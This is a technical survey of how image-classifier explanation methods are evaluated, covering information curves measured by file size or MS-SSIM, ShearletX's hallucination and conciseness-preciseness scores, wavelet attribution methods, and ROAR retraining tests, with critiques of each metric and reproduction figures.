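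The borders of the restored area also add bytes. In the example, all 64 bits that the compact block adds to the grey image describe edges that the original doesn't have. There is some reason to include these bytes, since a count of retained pixels ignores the bits needed to specify which pixels they are. But borders of the same length can add very different numbers of bytes. A border through a clear sky adds almost none because the sky looks much the same when blurred, while one through grass adds many.

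Both effects favour methods that select compact regions, as XRAI does. XRAI starts from Integrated Gradients with black and white baselines, and grouping those scores into regions raises the SIC area on ResNet50 from 0.575 to 0.749. This gain may come partly from better evidence and partly from smaller compressed files. Giving XRAI's segments random scores and testing them could help separate the two.

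Blurring pixels has advantages over blacking them out. Kapishnikov and colleagues say that the partly restored images look like real photographs with a soft background, and *Geometrically Guided Integrated Gradients* (2022) describes the curves as minimising off-distribution effects. But a blurred image still shows the colour of the water behind a duck. If the classifier relies on that colour, a heatmap that correctly marks the water gains little, because the blurred image already contains it. Kapishnikov and colleagues reply that the predictive power doesn't come from the blurred background, because restoring pixels in random order does badly. That result shows that the choice of pixels matters, but the background may still contribute, since every method starts from the same blurred background.

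Using file size as the measure also limits the choice of replacement values. Random noise, which the RDE and CartoonX tests use, barely compresses, so an image replaced entirely by noise could have the largest file.

### The same heatmaps on a different axis

*IDGI* (2023) proposed the best-known correction. The paper introduced a method, also called IDGI, for removing noise from Integrated Gradients and related methods. It tested 11 classifiers, each on the ImageNet validation images that it classified correctly, between 33,000 and 39,000 per classifier. It restored each image at 25 levels and used 100 bins.

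The partly restored images were spread unevenly over the bins, with few in the bins for small files. The curves were therefore erratic in the bins that matter most for sparse explanations. Insertion avoids this problem because, as Shanklin and colleagues note, its pixel counts are fixed independently of the explanation. With file size, the heatmap affects which bins its images fall into.

*IDGI* therefore replaces file size with MS-SSIM, a measure of how similar two images look, which runs from 0 to 1. This spread the images more evenly and gave smoother curves. It also changed the ranking of three existing methods: Integrated Gradients, Guided IG, which chooses a path that avoids noisy gradients, and Blur IG, which follows a path from a blurred image to the sharp one. These are the results for ResNet50V2:

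| Measure | Integrated Gradients | Guided IG | Blur IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion into a black image, by pixel count | 0.338 | 0.364 | 0.256 |
| AIC, by file size | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.189 |
| AIC, by MS-SSIM | 0.225 | 0.239 | 0.209 |

On all 11 classifiers, Blur IG has the lowest insertion score of these three methods but the largest AIC area when the horizontal axis is file size. When the axis is MS-SSIM, Guided IG has the largest area on all 11. The insertion test also uses a different starting image, but the two AIC tests differ only in the horizontal axis, so the choice of rate can decide which method ranks first. Adding IDGI improved all three methods on every classifier by all of these measures, so that result is much less sensitive to the choice of rate.

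MS-SSIM has its own weakness as a measure of rate, because it is designed to ignore details that people consider irrelevant but that a classifier may rely on. It also lacks the main advantage of file size, which is that bytes measure an amount of data.

### Reproducing the scores

Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, repeated the *IDGI* experiments on ten of the classifiers. PAIR's *Saliency Library*, the public code for XRAI and related methods, includes the performance information curves. However, *IDGI* used an unpublished, modified version of the code, so Singhi and Kumari had to rewrite it.

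The repeated tests confirmed most of IDGI's improvements, but by file size, IDGI made Blur IG worse on three classifiers and Integrated Gradients slightly worse on one. The areas were often far from the original ones. For Integrated Gradients with IDGI on InceptionV3, the AIC area was 0.554 instead of 0.343 by file size, and 0.347 instead of 0.333 by MS-SSIM. Across the ten classifiers, this method's AIC area differed from the original by up to 0.211 with file size but by no more than 0.045 with MS-SSIM. The two studies used pretrained networks from different software libraries, so the test code may not be the only cause of these differences.

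The area for the same method can differ almost tenfold between papers. For Integrated Gradients with a black baseline on ResNet50V2, the AIC area is 0.527 in *XRAI*, 0.162 in *IDGI* and 0.054 in *Strengthening Interpretability*. A random order scored 0.473 in *XRAI*, well above most methods' scores in *IDGI*.

The SIC area can also be too low to rank methods. On VGG16, Singhi and Kumari obtained 0.005 for each of Integrated Gradients, Guided IG and Blur IG, because the median image recovered almost none of its class probability until its compressed file was nearly back to full size. The AIC areas still distinguish the methods, at 0.041, 0.029 and 0.077 respectively.

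### Do the curves agree with human annotations?

In *XRAI*, Kapishnikov and colleagues also compared heatmaps with human outlines of objects. XRAI scored 0.836, Grad-CAM 0.742 and the three versions of Integrated Gradients between 0.709 and 0.729. This ranking resembled the one from the curves, so they suggested using the curves where no outlines exist.

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), which shares three authors with *XRAI*, gives a reason for doubt. On Open Images, another photograph collection, Grad-CAM agreed least with human annotations, scoring 0.474 compared with 0.606 for an edge detector. But Grad-CAM's SIC area was 0.662, above the edge detector's 0.537. As with the dog on the grass, this disagreement between the two measures is not necessarily a fault in the curves.

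In the same paper, the ranking of XRAI and Grad-CAM depends on the images. Grad-CAM had a slightly larger SIC area than XRAI on three ImageNet classifiers, for example 0.763 against 0.755 on ResNet. On Open Images, XRAI's area was larger, at 0.843 against 0.662.

### Adaptations up to 2026

*Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (2021) keeps the general design but plots the classifier's uncertainty against file size, to test explanations of that uncertainty. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023) reports AIC and SIC alongside insertion and deletion. It uses the abbreviation PIC for a different measure, the percentage of images on which confidence increases, so PIC in a table may refer to either one.

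In *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025) drop file size. They explain classifiers that divide a microscope slide into patches and label it positive if any patch contains a tumour. The prediction can change abruptly after a few important patches are restored, so they measure the number or share of patches restored, with many steps at the start. They begin with patches from slides of the opposite class instead of a blurred image. This makes sense for tumour slides, but their horizontal axis joins patch counts and percentages into one sequence of steps, so the area under the curve depends partly on how many steps they place in each part.

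File size has also been used to measure how hard an explanation is to read. *SketchXplain* (2026), which explains classifiers with line drawings, estimates visual complexity from the size of a JPEG XL file, assuming that denser images take more effort to interpret. Kapishnikov and colleagues made a related argument against grainy heatmaps, but the effort a person needs to read an explanation is a different quantity from the evidence a classifier needs.

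*DEX-AR* adapts the curves to models that answer in text, with perplexity in place of class probability. It also changes the normalisation to

(B(y) − B(b)) / (B(x) − B(b)),

where b is the fully obscured image. The scale then starts at 0, whereas in the white square example it starts at 0.4. With a blurred starting image, this would make the coarse evidence in the blur free, but *DEX-AR* starts from a uniform image, which contains none.

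In its results for one model, BakLLaVA, two methods swapped ranks between tests. Integrated Gradients fell from second of eight methods when the test removed the most relevant pixels to last on the information curve. Attention rollout, which combines a network's attention weights across layers, rose from last to second. The ordinary insertion test, which counts pixels, also placed rollout second and Integrated Gradients last, so the swap probably reflects the difference between removing evidence and retaining it, rather than the change from pixels to bytes.

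## ShearletX: scoring masks that do not rank coefficients

Insertion, deletion and the information curves all restore or remove parts of an image in order of relevance. An optimised mask often gives no such order, because most of its entries end up close to 0 or 1. In *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) introduced the mask method ShearletX and two scores that work without a ranking. One compares the class probability that a mask preserves with the amount of information it keeps. The other counts the edges that the mask adds to the picture.

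### Masks that draw their own evidence

The second score concerns a problem that Fong and Vedaldi (2017) first described in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. They looked for the smallest pixel mask whose deletion makes a network stop predicting the class. In one photograph, the mask should have removed a pole, but it put sharp shapes into the sky instead. In another, it added swirls along the rim of a cup. Both changes destroyed a confident prediction without showing what the network had relied on.

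A pixel mask can create patterns that aren't in the photograph by darkening parts of a bright, plain area. Suppose the sky has a brightness of 0.8 everywhere and the replacement is black. A mask entry of 0.5 turns a sky pixel into 0.4, so the mask can produce any greyscale picture in the sky with a brightness of up to 0.8. A mask meant to preserve the class "barn" could form a barn there, and the distortion would be low even though the photograph contains no such barn. These patterns are called explanation artefacts, and Kolek and colleagues show an example in which an unconstrained pixel mask produced a barn.

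Fong and Vedaldi used three remedies. They randomly shifted the image by up to three pixels during the optimisation, so that the mask could not depend on exact positions. They penalised differences between neighbouring mask entries. They also optimised a coarse mask of 28 × 28 entries and enlarged it eightfold, which rules out fine patterns.

*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) replaced most of these penalties with fixed conditions. The user chooses an area, such as 5%, 10% or 20% of the image, and the optimiser looks for the mask of that area that gives the highest class score. To enforce the area, it sorts the mask entries and penalises their squared distance from a list with the right numbers of zeros and ones. Each entry spreads over a small disc with soft edges, which guarantees a smooth mask. The method blurs everything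 outside the mask.

Repeating this for several areas gives the smallest area at which the class score reaches a chosen level. This resembles the rate-distortion function, but it sets a minimum score instead of limiting how much the score can change in either direction. In a photograph of a porcupine, about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole image.

Smoothness prevents artefacts, but a smooth mask can't separate patterns that lie close together. In one example from Kolek and colleagues, a child plays a harp, and a smooth mask that keeps the strings also keeps parts of the child behind them. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) proposes a compromise, a regularisation scheme that allows more detailed pixel masks. ShearletX drops the smoothness condition and optimises a mask on shearlet coefficients instead of pixels.

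### Shearlets

A shearlet is a small, elongated pattern with a particular position, width and orientation. Wavelets, which CartoonX uses, cover roughly square areas, so they need many coefficients to represent an edge. *On the sample complexity of Fourier compressed sensing* (2026) gives this as the reason for introducing shearlets.

All the shearlets in a system come from one basic pattern through three operations. Translation moves the pattern to another position. Scaling shrinks it to width a and length √a, so finer shearlets are longer relative to their width. Shearing slants it by shifting each row sideways in proportion to the row's height. A second set, with the horizontal and vertical axes swapped, covers the remaining directions.

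In an image with sides of length 1, a shearlet with a = 1/256 is 1/256 wide and 1/16 long. Covering an edge that crosses the image takes roughly 16 of these shearlets, compared with 256 squares of the same width. A length of √a also suits curved edges. A smooth curve departs from its tangent by an amount proportional to the square of the distance, so over a length of √a the departure is proportional to a, the shearlet's width.

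The drawback of the shearlet representation is its size. A 256 × 256 image has 65,536 pixel positions and the same number of wavelet coefficients per colour channel. The shearlet transform in this study produces 49 coefficients for every position, one for each combination of scale and orientation. One mask covers all three colour channels, so it has 49 × 65,536 = 3,211,264 entries. Keeping 1% of these entries leaves 32,113, about half the number of pixels in the image, while keeping 1% of the pixels leaves only 655. The shares of coefficients retained by ShearletX and by a pixel method are therefore not comparable.

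### What ShearletX optimises

Write h for the image's shearlet coefficients, m for the mask, v for random replacement values and p for the class probability after conversion back to pixels. ShearletX looks for the mask that maximises

E[p(m·h + (1 − m)·v)] − λ₁‖m‖₁ − λ₂‖e‖₁,

where e is the explanation, meaning the masked coefficients m·h converted back to pixels. The first term rewards a high class probability, and the second penalises the number of coefficients kept, as in RDE. But RDE also penalises a rise in the probability above its original value, whereas ShearletX rewards it.

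The third term is new and penalizes spatial energy, the sum of the explanation's absolute pixel values. In CartoonX, one coarse wavelet coefficient could fill a large area with blur and be penalized no more than one fine coefficient. If a coarse coefficient fills 32 × 32 pixels with a brightness of 0.5, it adds only 1 to the second term but 512 to the third. A blurred area therefore remains only if it raises the class probability enough to outweigh this penalty. For example, ShearletX kept the brown of a foxhound's head and the green of a frog. Black areas add nothing to the penalty, so a viewer still can't tell whether the mask kept or deleted them.

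Kolek and colleagues use λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 2. If the penalties were plain sums, the penalty for keeping a single coefficient would be as large as the whole class probability, so the program presumably uses averages. The replacement values are uniform noise that matches the mean and spread of the coefficients at each scale and orientation. The optimiser takes 300 steps with 16 noise samples each, or 4,800 classifier runs, far fewer than the 128,000 in the original CartoonX procedure.

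The paper also adds the spatial penalty to CartoonX and calls the result WaveletX. WaveletX is a useful control because it has the same objective as ShearletX and differs mainly in the representation, although it also uses a different λ₂ (10). On MobileNetV3-Small, ShearletX took 54.26 seconds per image, smooth pixel masks 11.61, WaveletX 7.99 and Integrated Gradients 0.31.

### Can masking shearlets create new edges?

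In a plain sky, the fine shearlet coefficients are close to zero, and they stay close to zero whatever the mask multiplies them by, so a shearlet mask can hardly create edges there. Kolek and colleagues prove that for continuous images, which have unlimited resolution, multiplying shearlet coefficients by a bounded mask creates no new edges.

In the ShearletX paper, an image's edges are its wavefront set, the positions and directions in which the image changes abruptly. A position and direction are outside this set if the matching shearlet coefficients shrink faster than any power of the scale as the scale goes to zero. No mask entry exceeds 1, so masking can't make these coefficients shrink more slowly, and therefore can't create an edge where the original image has none.

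The proof has a gap because it assumes that the masked image's shearlet coefficients equal the original coefficients multiplied by the mask. This is true for an orthonormal wavelet basis, but generally not for a redundant representation. For example, suppose we represent a number x by two copies, (x, x), and recover it by averaging them. The mask (1, 0) leaves (x, 0), which averages to x/2. But the coefficients of x/2 are (x/2, x/2), not (x, 0). The conclusion may well still hold, because shearlets that differ greatly in position, scale or direction hardly overlap, but the published argument doesn't prove it.

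A second theorem makes a similar claim for wavelets, but it needs the wavelets to be smooth, a condition missing from its statement. Haar wavelets have jumps, and masking can expose them at any resolution. For example, a row of pixels with values 1, 3, 5, 7 rises evenly, but keeping only its average and its coarse Haar detail gives 2, 2, 6, 6, which has a sharp edge in the middle.

Both theorems concern the limit of ever finer detail, while a digital image stops at the pixel. The number of new edges in practice is therefore a matter for measurement. Kolek and colleagues define the hallucination score as

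number of edge pixels in the explanation but not in the original ÷ number of edge pixels in the original.

If the original image has 2,000 edge pixels and the explanation has 300, of which 60 are new, the score is 60/2,000, or 0.03. An explanation with only 60 edge pixels, all of them new, gets the same score. Dividing by the explanation's own edge pixels would separate the two cases, giving 0.2 and 1. Dividing by the original's edge pixels favours sparse explanations, which are the kind ShearletX produces.

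### The conciseness-preciseness score

The other score, which the paper shortens to CP, is

CP = retained class probability ÷ retained image information.

The numerator is the class probability after masking divided by the probability before. The denominator is the information in the masked image divided by the information in the original. A higher score is better. The paper measures information in three ways:

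- CP-Entropy uses the exponential of the entropy of the coefficients in the method's own representation (pixels, wavelets or shearlets).
- CP-ℓ1 uses the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, again in the method's own representation.
- CP-ℓ1 Pixel uses the sum of absolute pixel values for every method.

The entropy version squares the coefficients and divides each square by their total, giving shares qᵢ that add up to 1. The entropy is H = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ, and exp(H) is roughly the number of coefficients over which the image's energy is spread. With four equal coefficients, every share is 1/4, so H = ln 4 and exp(H) = 4. If the mask keeps one of them, its share is 1, H = 0 and exp(H) = 1, so the retained information is 1/4. If the class probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the retained probability is 0.75, and CP is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3.

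The two versions measured in the method's own representation partly solve the problem of different units. Suppose the earlier classifier, which outputs the average brightness of a 4 × 4 image, receives a uniformly grey image. The Haar explanation needs one coefficient, while the pixel explanation needs all 16 pixels. But that one coefficient holds all the information in the Haar representation, just as the 16 pixels hold all the information in the pixel representation, so both explanations retain 100% of the information and score 1.

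Entropy, however, describes how evenly the energy is spread and not how much of it remains. The two versions can therefore disagree badly about the same mask:

| Coefficients | Mask | Retained information, entropy | Retained information, ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 10, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 10, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 2.55 | 0.23 |

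In the last row, the mask deletes the largest coefficient, and the "retained information" rises to 255% because the remaining energy is spread more evenly. The pixel version avoids this problem and, like compressed file size, gives all methods a common unit. But it measures brightness, so a mask that keeps only a black cat on a white wall retains almost no information by this measure.

All three versions are also ratios, so a tiny denominator can make up for a very poor numerator. A mask that keeps 1% of the information and 5% of the class probability scores 5. A mask that keeps 25% of the information and all of the probability scores only 4, although only it preserves the prediction. If the original probability is 0.8, the first mask leaves 0.04 and has a squared distortion of 0.58, while the second has none. Averaging over images makes this worse. If nine images score 4 and one scores 100,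 the mean is 13.6. Reporting the retained probability at a fixed level of information would avoid both problems.

### The comparison on 500 photographs

Kolek and colleagues computed both scores for 500 random ImageNet validation images with a ResNet18 classifier. They compared ShearletX with WaveletX, smooth pixel masks with an area of 20%, and pixel masks without a smoothness condition. They report the results in scatter plots and text, without a table of means.

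The unconstrained pixel masks had the highest CP-Entropy scores, but also extremely high hallucination scores. Smooth pixel masks added almost no new edges. ShearletX and WaveletX added moderately more, but far fewer than the worst unconstrained masks. ShearletX beat WaveletX and the smooth masks on all three versions of CP, and had a slightly lower hallucination score than WaveletX. The pattern was the same with smooth masks of 5% and 10%, and with MobileNetV3-Small.

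The low hallucination scores support the theorems' prediction for digital images. ShearletX's lead over WaveletX is the paper's best evidence that shearlets themselves help, since the two methods share an objective.

The lead over smooth masks is harder to interpret. A smooth mask with a fixed area of 20% retains about 20% of the ℓ1 pixel information if the area it keeps has average brightness. Its CP score is then at most 5, unless masking raises the class probability above its original value. The amount that ShearletX keeps is not fixed in advance. The denominator of CP-ℓ1 Pixel is also the spatial penalty divided by a constant for each image, so ShearletX optimises a weighted difference between the two quantities whose ratio is the score. However, ShearletX replaces what the mask removes with noise during optimisation, while the score uses the masked image itself.

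### Insertion and deletion with an incomplete ranking

The paper's supplement also reports insertion and deletion curves for 50 ImageNet images and three classifiers (MobileNetV3-Small, ResNet18 and VGG16). The test zeroes out shearlet coefficients for ShearletX, and pixels for Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop.

In the insertion curves, the class probability rises fastest at first for ShearletX, then peaks and collapses. By then, the test has restored the coefficients that the mask selected. The mask gave the others values of about zero, so the test restores them in arbitrary order. The deletion curves show the same fault more mildly, as the probability falls quickly and then more slowly. RDE lost its lead at high rates on STL-10 for a similar reason.

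The area under such a curve would mostly reflect coefficients that the mask was not designed to rank. The early part of the curve is more informative, but the horizontal axis shows the share of coefficients restored, so at any given share ShearletX has restored 49 times as many values per colour channel as the pixel methods.

A second version of the test avoids both difficulties. It ranks pixels by their absolute value in the finished ShearletX explanation, then restores or deletes them in that order, replacing deleted pixels with blur. Kolek and colleagues lowered both penalties to 0.5 so that fewer pixels would tie at zero. This ranking had the best insertion curves on two of the three classifiers, and its deletion curves were competitive but not the best. The result is more convincing than the CP scores because all the methods restore the same kind of unit and Kolek and colleagues did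 not invent the test. But the test covers only 50 images and omits smooth pixel masks, the closest competing method.

### Should a method's authors propose its metrics?

ShearletX performs best overall on two scores that its developers introduced. Developers of explanation methods often introduce their own scores. LRP's developers proposed AOPC, RISE's proposed deletion and insertion, and XRAI's proposed the information curves.

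There are good reasons to introduce new scores with ShearletX. People who work on a new kind of explanation are often the first to notice that existing tests don't fit it. Tests such as AOPC require a ranking, which a mask doesn't provide. The artefacts that the hallucination score measures had also been a known problem for five years. The new scores don't always favour ShearletX, since smooth masks have fewer new edges and unconstrained masks have a higher CP-Entropy.

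Evidence from other fields nevertheless suggests caution about comparisons in papers that introduce a method. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* found that new methods beat older ones in 18 of 19 comparisons in the papers that introduced them, but in only 64.3% of later, neutral comparisons. The second figure is still above 50%, so part of the reported progress was real. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews methods for training data in which one class is rare. Of 69 studies that proposed a method, 68 ranked their own method best overall, and the exception was the only study that had registered its protocol in advance.

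These figures concern whole study designs, and the metric is only one part of a design. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022) therefore suggests exchanging designs, so that each method is tested with the design its rival's authors chose. For masks, one could measure how small an area ShearletX needs to preserve the class score, which is the question Fong and colleagues pose, and score their masks by CP.

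*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) compared established metrics that are supposed to measure the same property and found that a method's rank often depends on which metric is used, more so for some methods than for others. Authors who can choose or invent a metric therefore have considerable influence over the result, even when they act in good faith.

Publishing a metric's weaknesses together with its results is more practical than banning new metrics, which would be too strict because someone has to propose them. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes a standard form for this, with fields for known failure cases and for ways to score well without a better explanation. For CP, the second field would include masks that keep almost nothing, and for the hallucination score, it would include sparse explanations made entirely of new edges.

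### Ranking wavelet coefficients with gradients

The wavelet attribution method (WAM) of Kasmi and colleagues avoids the ordering problem because it produces a heatmap instead of a mask. Its two versions, WAM-SG and WAM-IG, are the wavelet forms of SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients described earlier.

They tested both on 1,000 ImageNet images with four classifiers: a ResNet, a ConvNeXt, an EfficientNet and a vision transformer (DeiT). Their main measure, faithfulness, is the insertion score minus the deletion score. They also report μ-Fidelity, the correlation between the total relevance of each random set of features and the drop in class probability when that set is replaced. The table gives averages over the four classifiers. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM.

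| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Faithfulness | μ-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAM-SG | 0.539 | 0.153 | 0.386 | 0.213 |
| WAM-IG | 0.473 | 0.099 | 0.373 | 0.171 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.406 | 0.299 | 0.107 | 0.164 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.419 | 0.336 | 0.083 | 0.178 |
| Gradient | 0.214 | 0.189 | 0.025 | 0.179 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.149 | 0.140 | 0.009 | 0.222 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.150 | 0.149 | 0.001 | 0.228 |
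| Guided Backprop | 0.158 | 0.157 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

WAM-SG had the best insertion score on all four classifiers and WAM-IG the best deletion score. Their lead in faithfulness is very large. But the test removes and restores wavelet coefficients for WAM and pixels for the other methods, replacing removed values with zeros in both cases. As with CartoonX, the scores therefore don't show how much of the lead comes from a better ranking and how much from the representation.

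Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop and SmoothGrad all score higher than either version of WAM on μ-Fidelity. A random set of wavelet coefficients lacks the main advantage of a well-chosen one, so we would expect this pattern if much of WAM's lead elsewhere came from the representation.

Kasmi and colleagues also report that, for images, WAM-IG's insertion and deletion scores are identical to eight decimal places across Haar, Daubechies and biorthogonal wavelets. The complete image is the same in every wavelet basis, but partly restored images should differ at least slightly, so the test program may not have used the different wavelets as intended.

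They also optimised masks on wavelet coefficients and could set up to 90% of the coefficients to zero while keeping the class score similar to the original or better. This shows that a small share of the coefficients can be enough to preserve the score, but the control suggested for CartoonX, ranking coefficients by size alone, would be just as useful here. That control matters particularly for WAM-IG because it multiplies each gradient by the size of the coefficient. When the researchers randomised a network's weights layer by layer, WAM-IG's explanations changed less than WAM-SG's. They attribute this to a preference for coarse scales that even untrained networks have.

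### A successor tested in pixels

*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* introduced Wavelet Find-and-Refine (WaFR) in November 2026. WaFR makes comparison easier because it uses wavelets to describe the heatmap, while the test removes and restores pixels for every method. For an ordinary photograph, WaFR divides the image into 16 × 16 patches, hides random combinations of them 1,023 times, and estimates how much each patch contributes to the class score. The estimate is a sparse combination of single patches and Haar patterns that cover several patches.

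A sparse estimate of patch relevance has the same problem as ShearletX, because it gives many patches a relevance of exactly zero and so cannot rank them. One method breaks these ties by adding a dense estimate with a weight of 0.15. For each patch, the dense estimate is the average class probability when the patch is visible minus the average when it is hidden. Computing it requires no further classifier runs.

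The study used 1,000 ImageNet images. PartitionSHAP is a version of SHAP that divides the image into nested regions. WCAM, an older method from Kasmi and others' *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution* (2023), measures the effect of masking regions of the wavelet transform.

| Method | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | μ-Fidelity, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, VGG16 | μ-Fidelity, VGG16 |
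|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaFR | 0.069 | 0.717 | 0.537 | 0.049 | 0.640 | 0.570 |
| PartitionSHAP | 0.066 | 0.734 | 0.494 | 0.051 | 0.659 | 0.533 |
| RISE | 0.130 | 0.736 | 0.382 | 0.115 | 0.675 | 0.386 |
| WCAM | 0.182 | 0.649 | 0.316 | 0.167 | 0.573 | 0.317 |
| Random map | 0.152 | 0.352 | −0.050 | 0.090 | 0.239 | −0.043 |

WaFR leads clearly only on μ-Fidelity. It is close to PartitionSHAP on deletion, while RISE and PartitionSHAP have better insertion scores on both classifiers. On deletion, the random map beats WCAM with both networks and beats RISE with VGG16. This may be because it scatters the removed pixels, which Wang and Wang found lowers the class score quickly.

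The study also removed the Haar patterns from WaFR's estimate and left the rest unchanged. Insertion scores fell by 0.019 on ResNet-50 and 0.026 on VGG16, but deletion scores improved by 0.012 and 0.005. With pixels as the common unit, wavelets made only a small difference in this method, helping insertion and hurting deletion.

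## ROAR and ROAD: separating lost evidence from unfamiliar images

The tests described so far run the original classifier on altered images, so a change in its output could come from lost evidence or from the image being unlike those it was trained on. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how large the second effect can be. A ResNet-50 classifier was 76.68% accurate on intact ImageNet photographs, but its accuracy fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with the average colour. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the evidence, but the original network could not use it.

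A rate-distortion comparison at 10% of the pixels uses similar images, so the damage itself may cause much of the distortion it measures.

### How ROAR works

Hooker and colleagues therefore retrain the classifier before they judge a heatmap. They call the test ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

1. Train a classifier and compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average value of each colour channel.
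3. Train a new network with the same architecture on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Train five such networks and average their accuracy.

A larger loss of accuracy counts as a better result. Hooker and colleagues first tried the idea on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the class. They ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made this ranking look good, but with retraining, accuracy held until the test had removed all 12 useless inputs, or 75% of the total.

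Hooker and colleagues ran their main experiments on ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). They tested three basic methods: gradient sensitivity, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. They also combined 15 noisy heatmaps per image in three ways: SmoothGrad averages them, SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance instead. A random order and an edge detector served as controls.

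The study also reversed the test by keeping the top-ranked pixels and replacing the rest, a method called keep and retrain. The two tests required 540 altered datasets, with five training runs on each. The table shows the accuracy of the retrained networks in percent. A better explanation leads to lower accuracy when its top-ranked pixels are removed and higher accuracy when they are kept.

| Method | ImageNet, top 90% removed | ImageNet, top 10% kept | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, top 10% kept |
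|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 63.53 | 63.60 | 38.12 | 37.24 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 65.79 | 44.33 | 44.81 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 67.63 | 56.08 | 57.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 70.38 | 60.30 | 62.64 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38 | 71.03 | 59.76 | 62.59 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared of the gradient | 11.09 | 63.25 | 12.40 | 55.32 |
| VarGrad of the gradient | 10.41 | 53.38 | 9.23 | 55.03 |

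The removal columns show ROAR's best-known result. All three basic methods did worse than a random order, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better than random. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than the basic methods.

The methods rank very differently in the retention columns. On ImageNet, Guided Backprop is best and VarGrad falls below the random order. On Birdsnap, all five explanation methods beat the random order by more than 17 percentage points. Hooker and colleagues treat keep and retrain as the weaker test because it separates the methods less clearly. But it is more relevant to a rate-distortion comparison because it tests whether the top-ranked pixels are enough. ROAR's negative result for the basic methods therefore does not show that they select bad pixels to keep.

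### What a retrained network measures

Sarpong and Commey count ROAR and keep-and-retrain among the more defensible tests, despite the computation they require, because both control for the change in the images. But an explanation is supposed to describe the original network, and retraining produces a different one. Suppose the original network recognises dogs by the grass, and a correct heatmap marks the grass. ROAR removes the grass, the new network learns to recognise the dogs themselves, and accuracy stays high, so the correct heatmap gets a bad score.

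Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks differ, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have carried the same information. To detect such redundancy, they test several removal levels and look for a sudden drop in accuracy once the last copy is gone. This works for copies that the heatmap also ranks highly, but not for evidence that the original network ignored, because a correct heatmap ranks that evidence last.

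Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, identify another problem with negative relevance scores. Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs of boats and 100 of ducks, and water is visible in 80 of the boat photographs and 40 of the duck photographs. Water is evidence for "boat", so a heatmap gives it positive relevance in boat photographs and negative relevance in duck photographs. ROAR therefore removes the water from the boat photographs but leaves it in the duck photographs. Two thirds of the photographs with water originally showed boats, but now they all show ducks, so the new network can use water to identify ducks.

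Cai and colleagues prove that evidence shared between classes can become more informative in this way. Their argument fits Hooker and colleagues' finding that squaring the scores of the basic methods, which discards the sign, moved those methods from below the random order to slightly above it.

One remedy is to keep the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them. Cai and colleagues tested the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) and STL-10, replacing 90% of the pixels. All three methods did worse than random under ROAR. When the top 10% were kept instead, Integrated Gradients was consistently the best of the three. Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that the test works, because theory favours Integrated Gradients. This is weak support, because the test is partly meant to check whether the theory holds in practice.

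They also adjust the network's last layer instead of retraining the whole network, using 10% of the training images and 10% of the training rounds. This is about 100 times faster and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. For a Swin transformer on ImageNet, Integrated Gradients ranked pixels no better than a random order, whether the test kept the top-ranked pixels or removed them.

Keep and retrain produces a curve like a rate-distortion curve, with accuracy in place of distortion. But accuracy is measured over a whole dataset, so it can't show how well an explanation works for one image. Measuring distortion between the original and retrained networks would not solve this, because their outputs would differ slightly even with every pixel kept, and the curve would not end at zero.

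### Evidence in the shape of the mask

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) analysed another side effect of retraining in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. The arrangement of the missing pixels can reveal the class to the new network.

Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A perfect heatmap marks the object, and ROAR paints over it. The network retrained on these images can then find the answer from the position of the painted area, so its accuracy stays at 100% and the heatmap gets the worst possible ROAR score.

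Rong and colleagues express this with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

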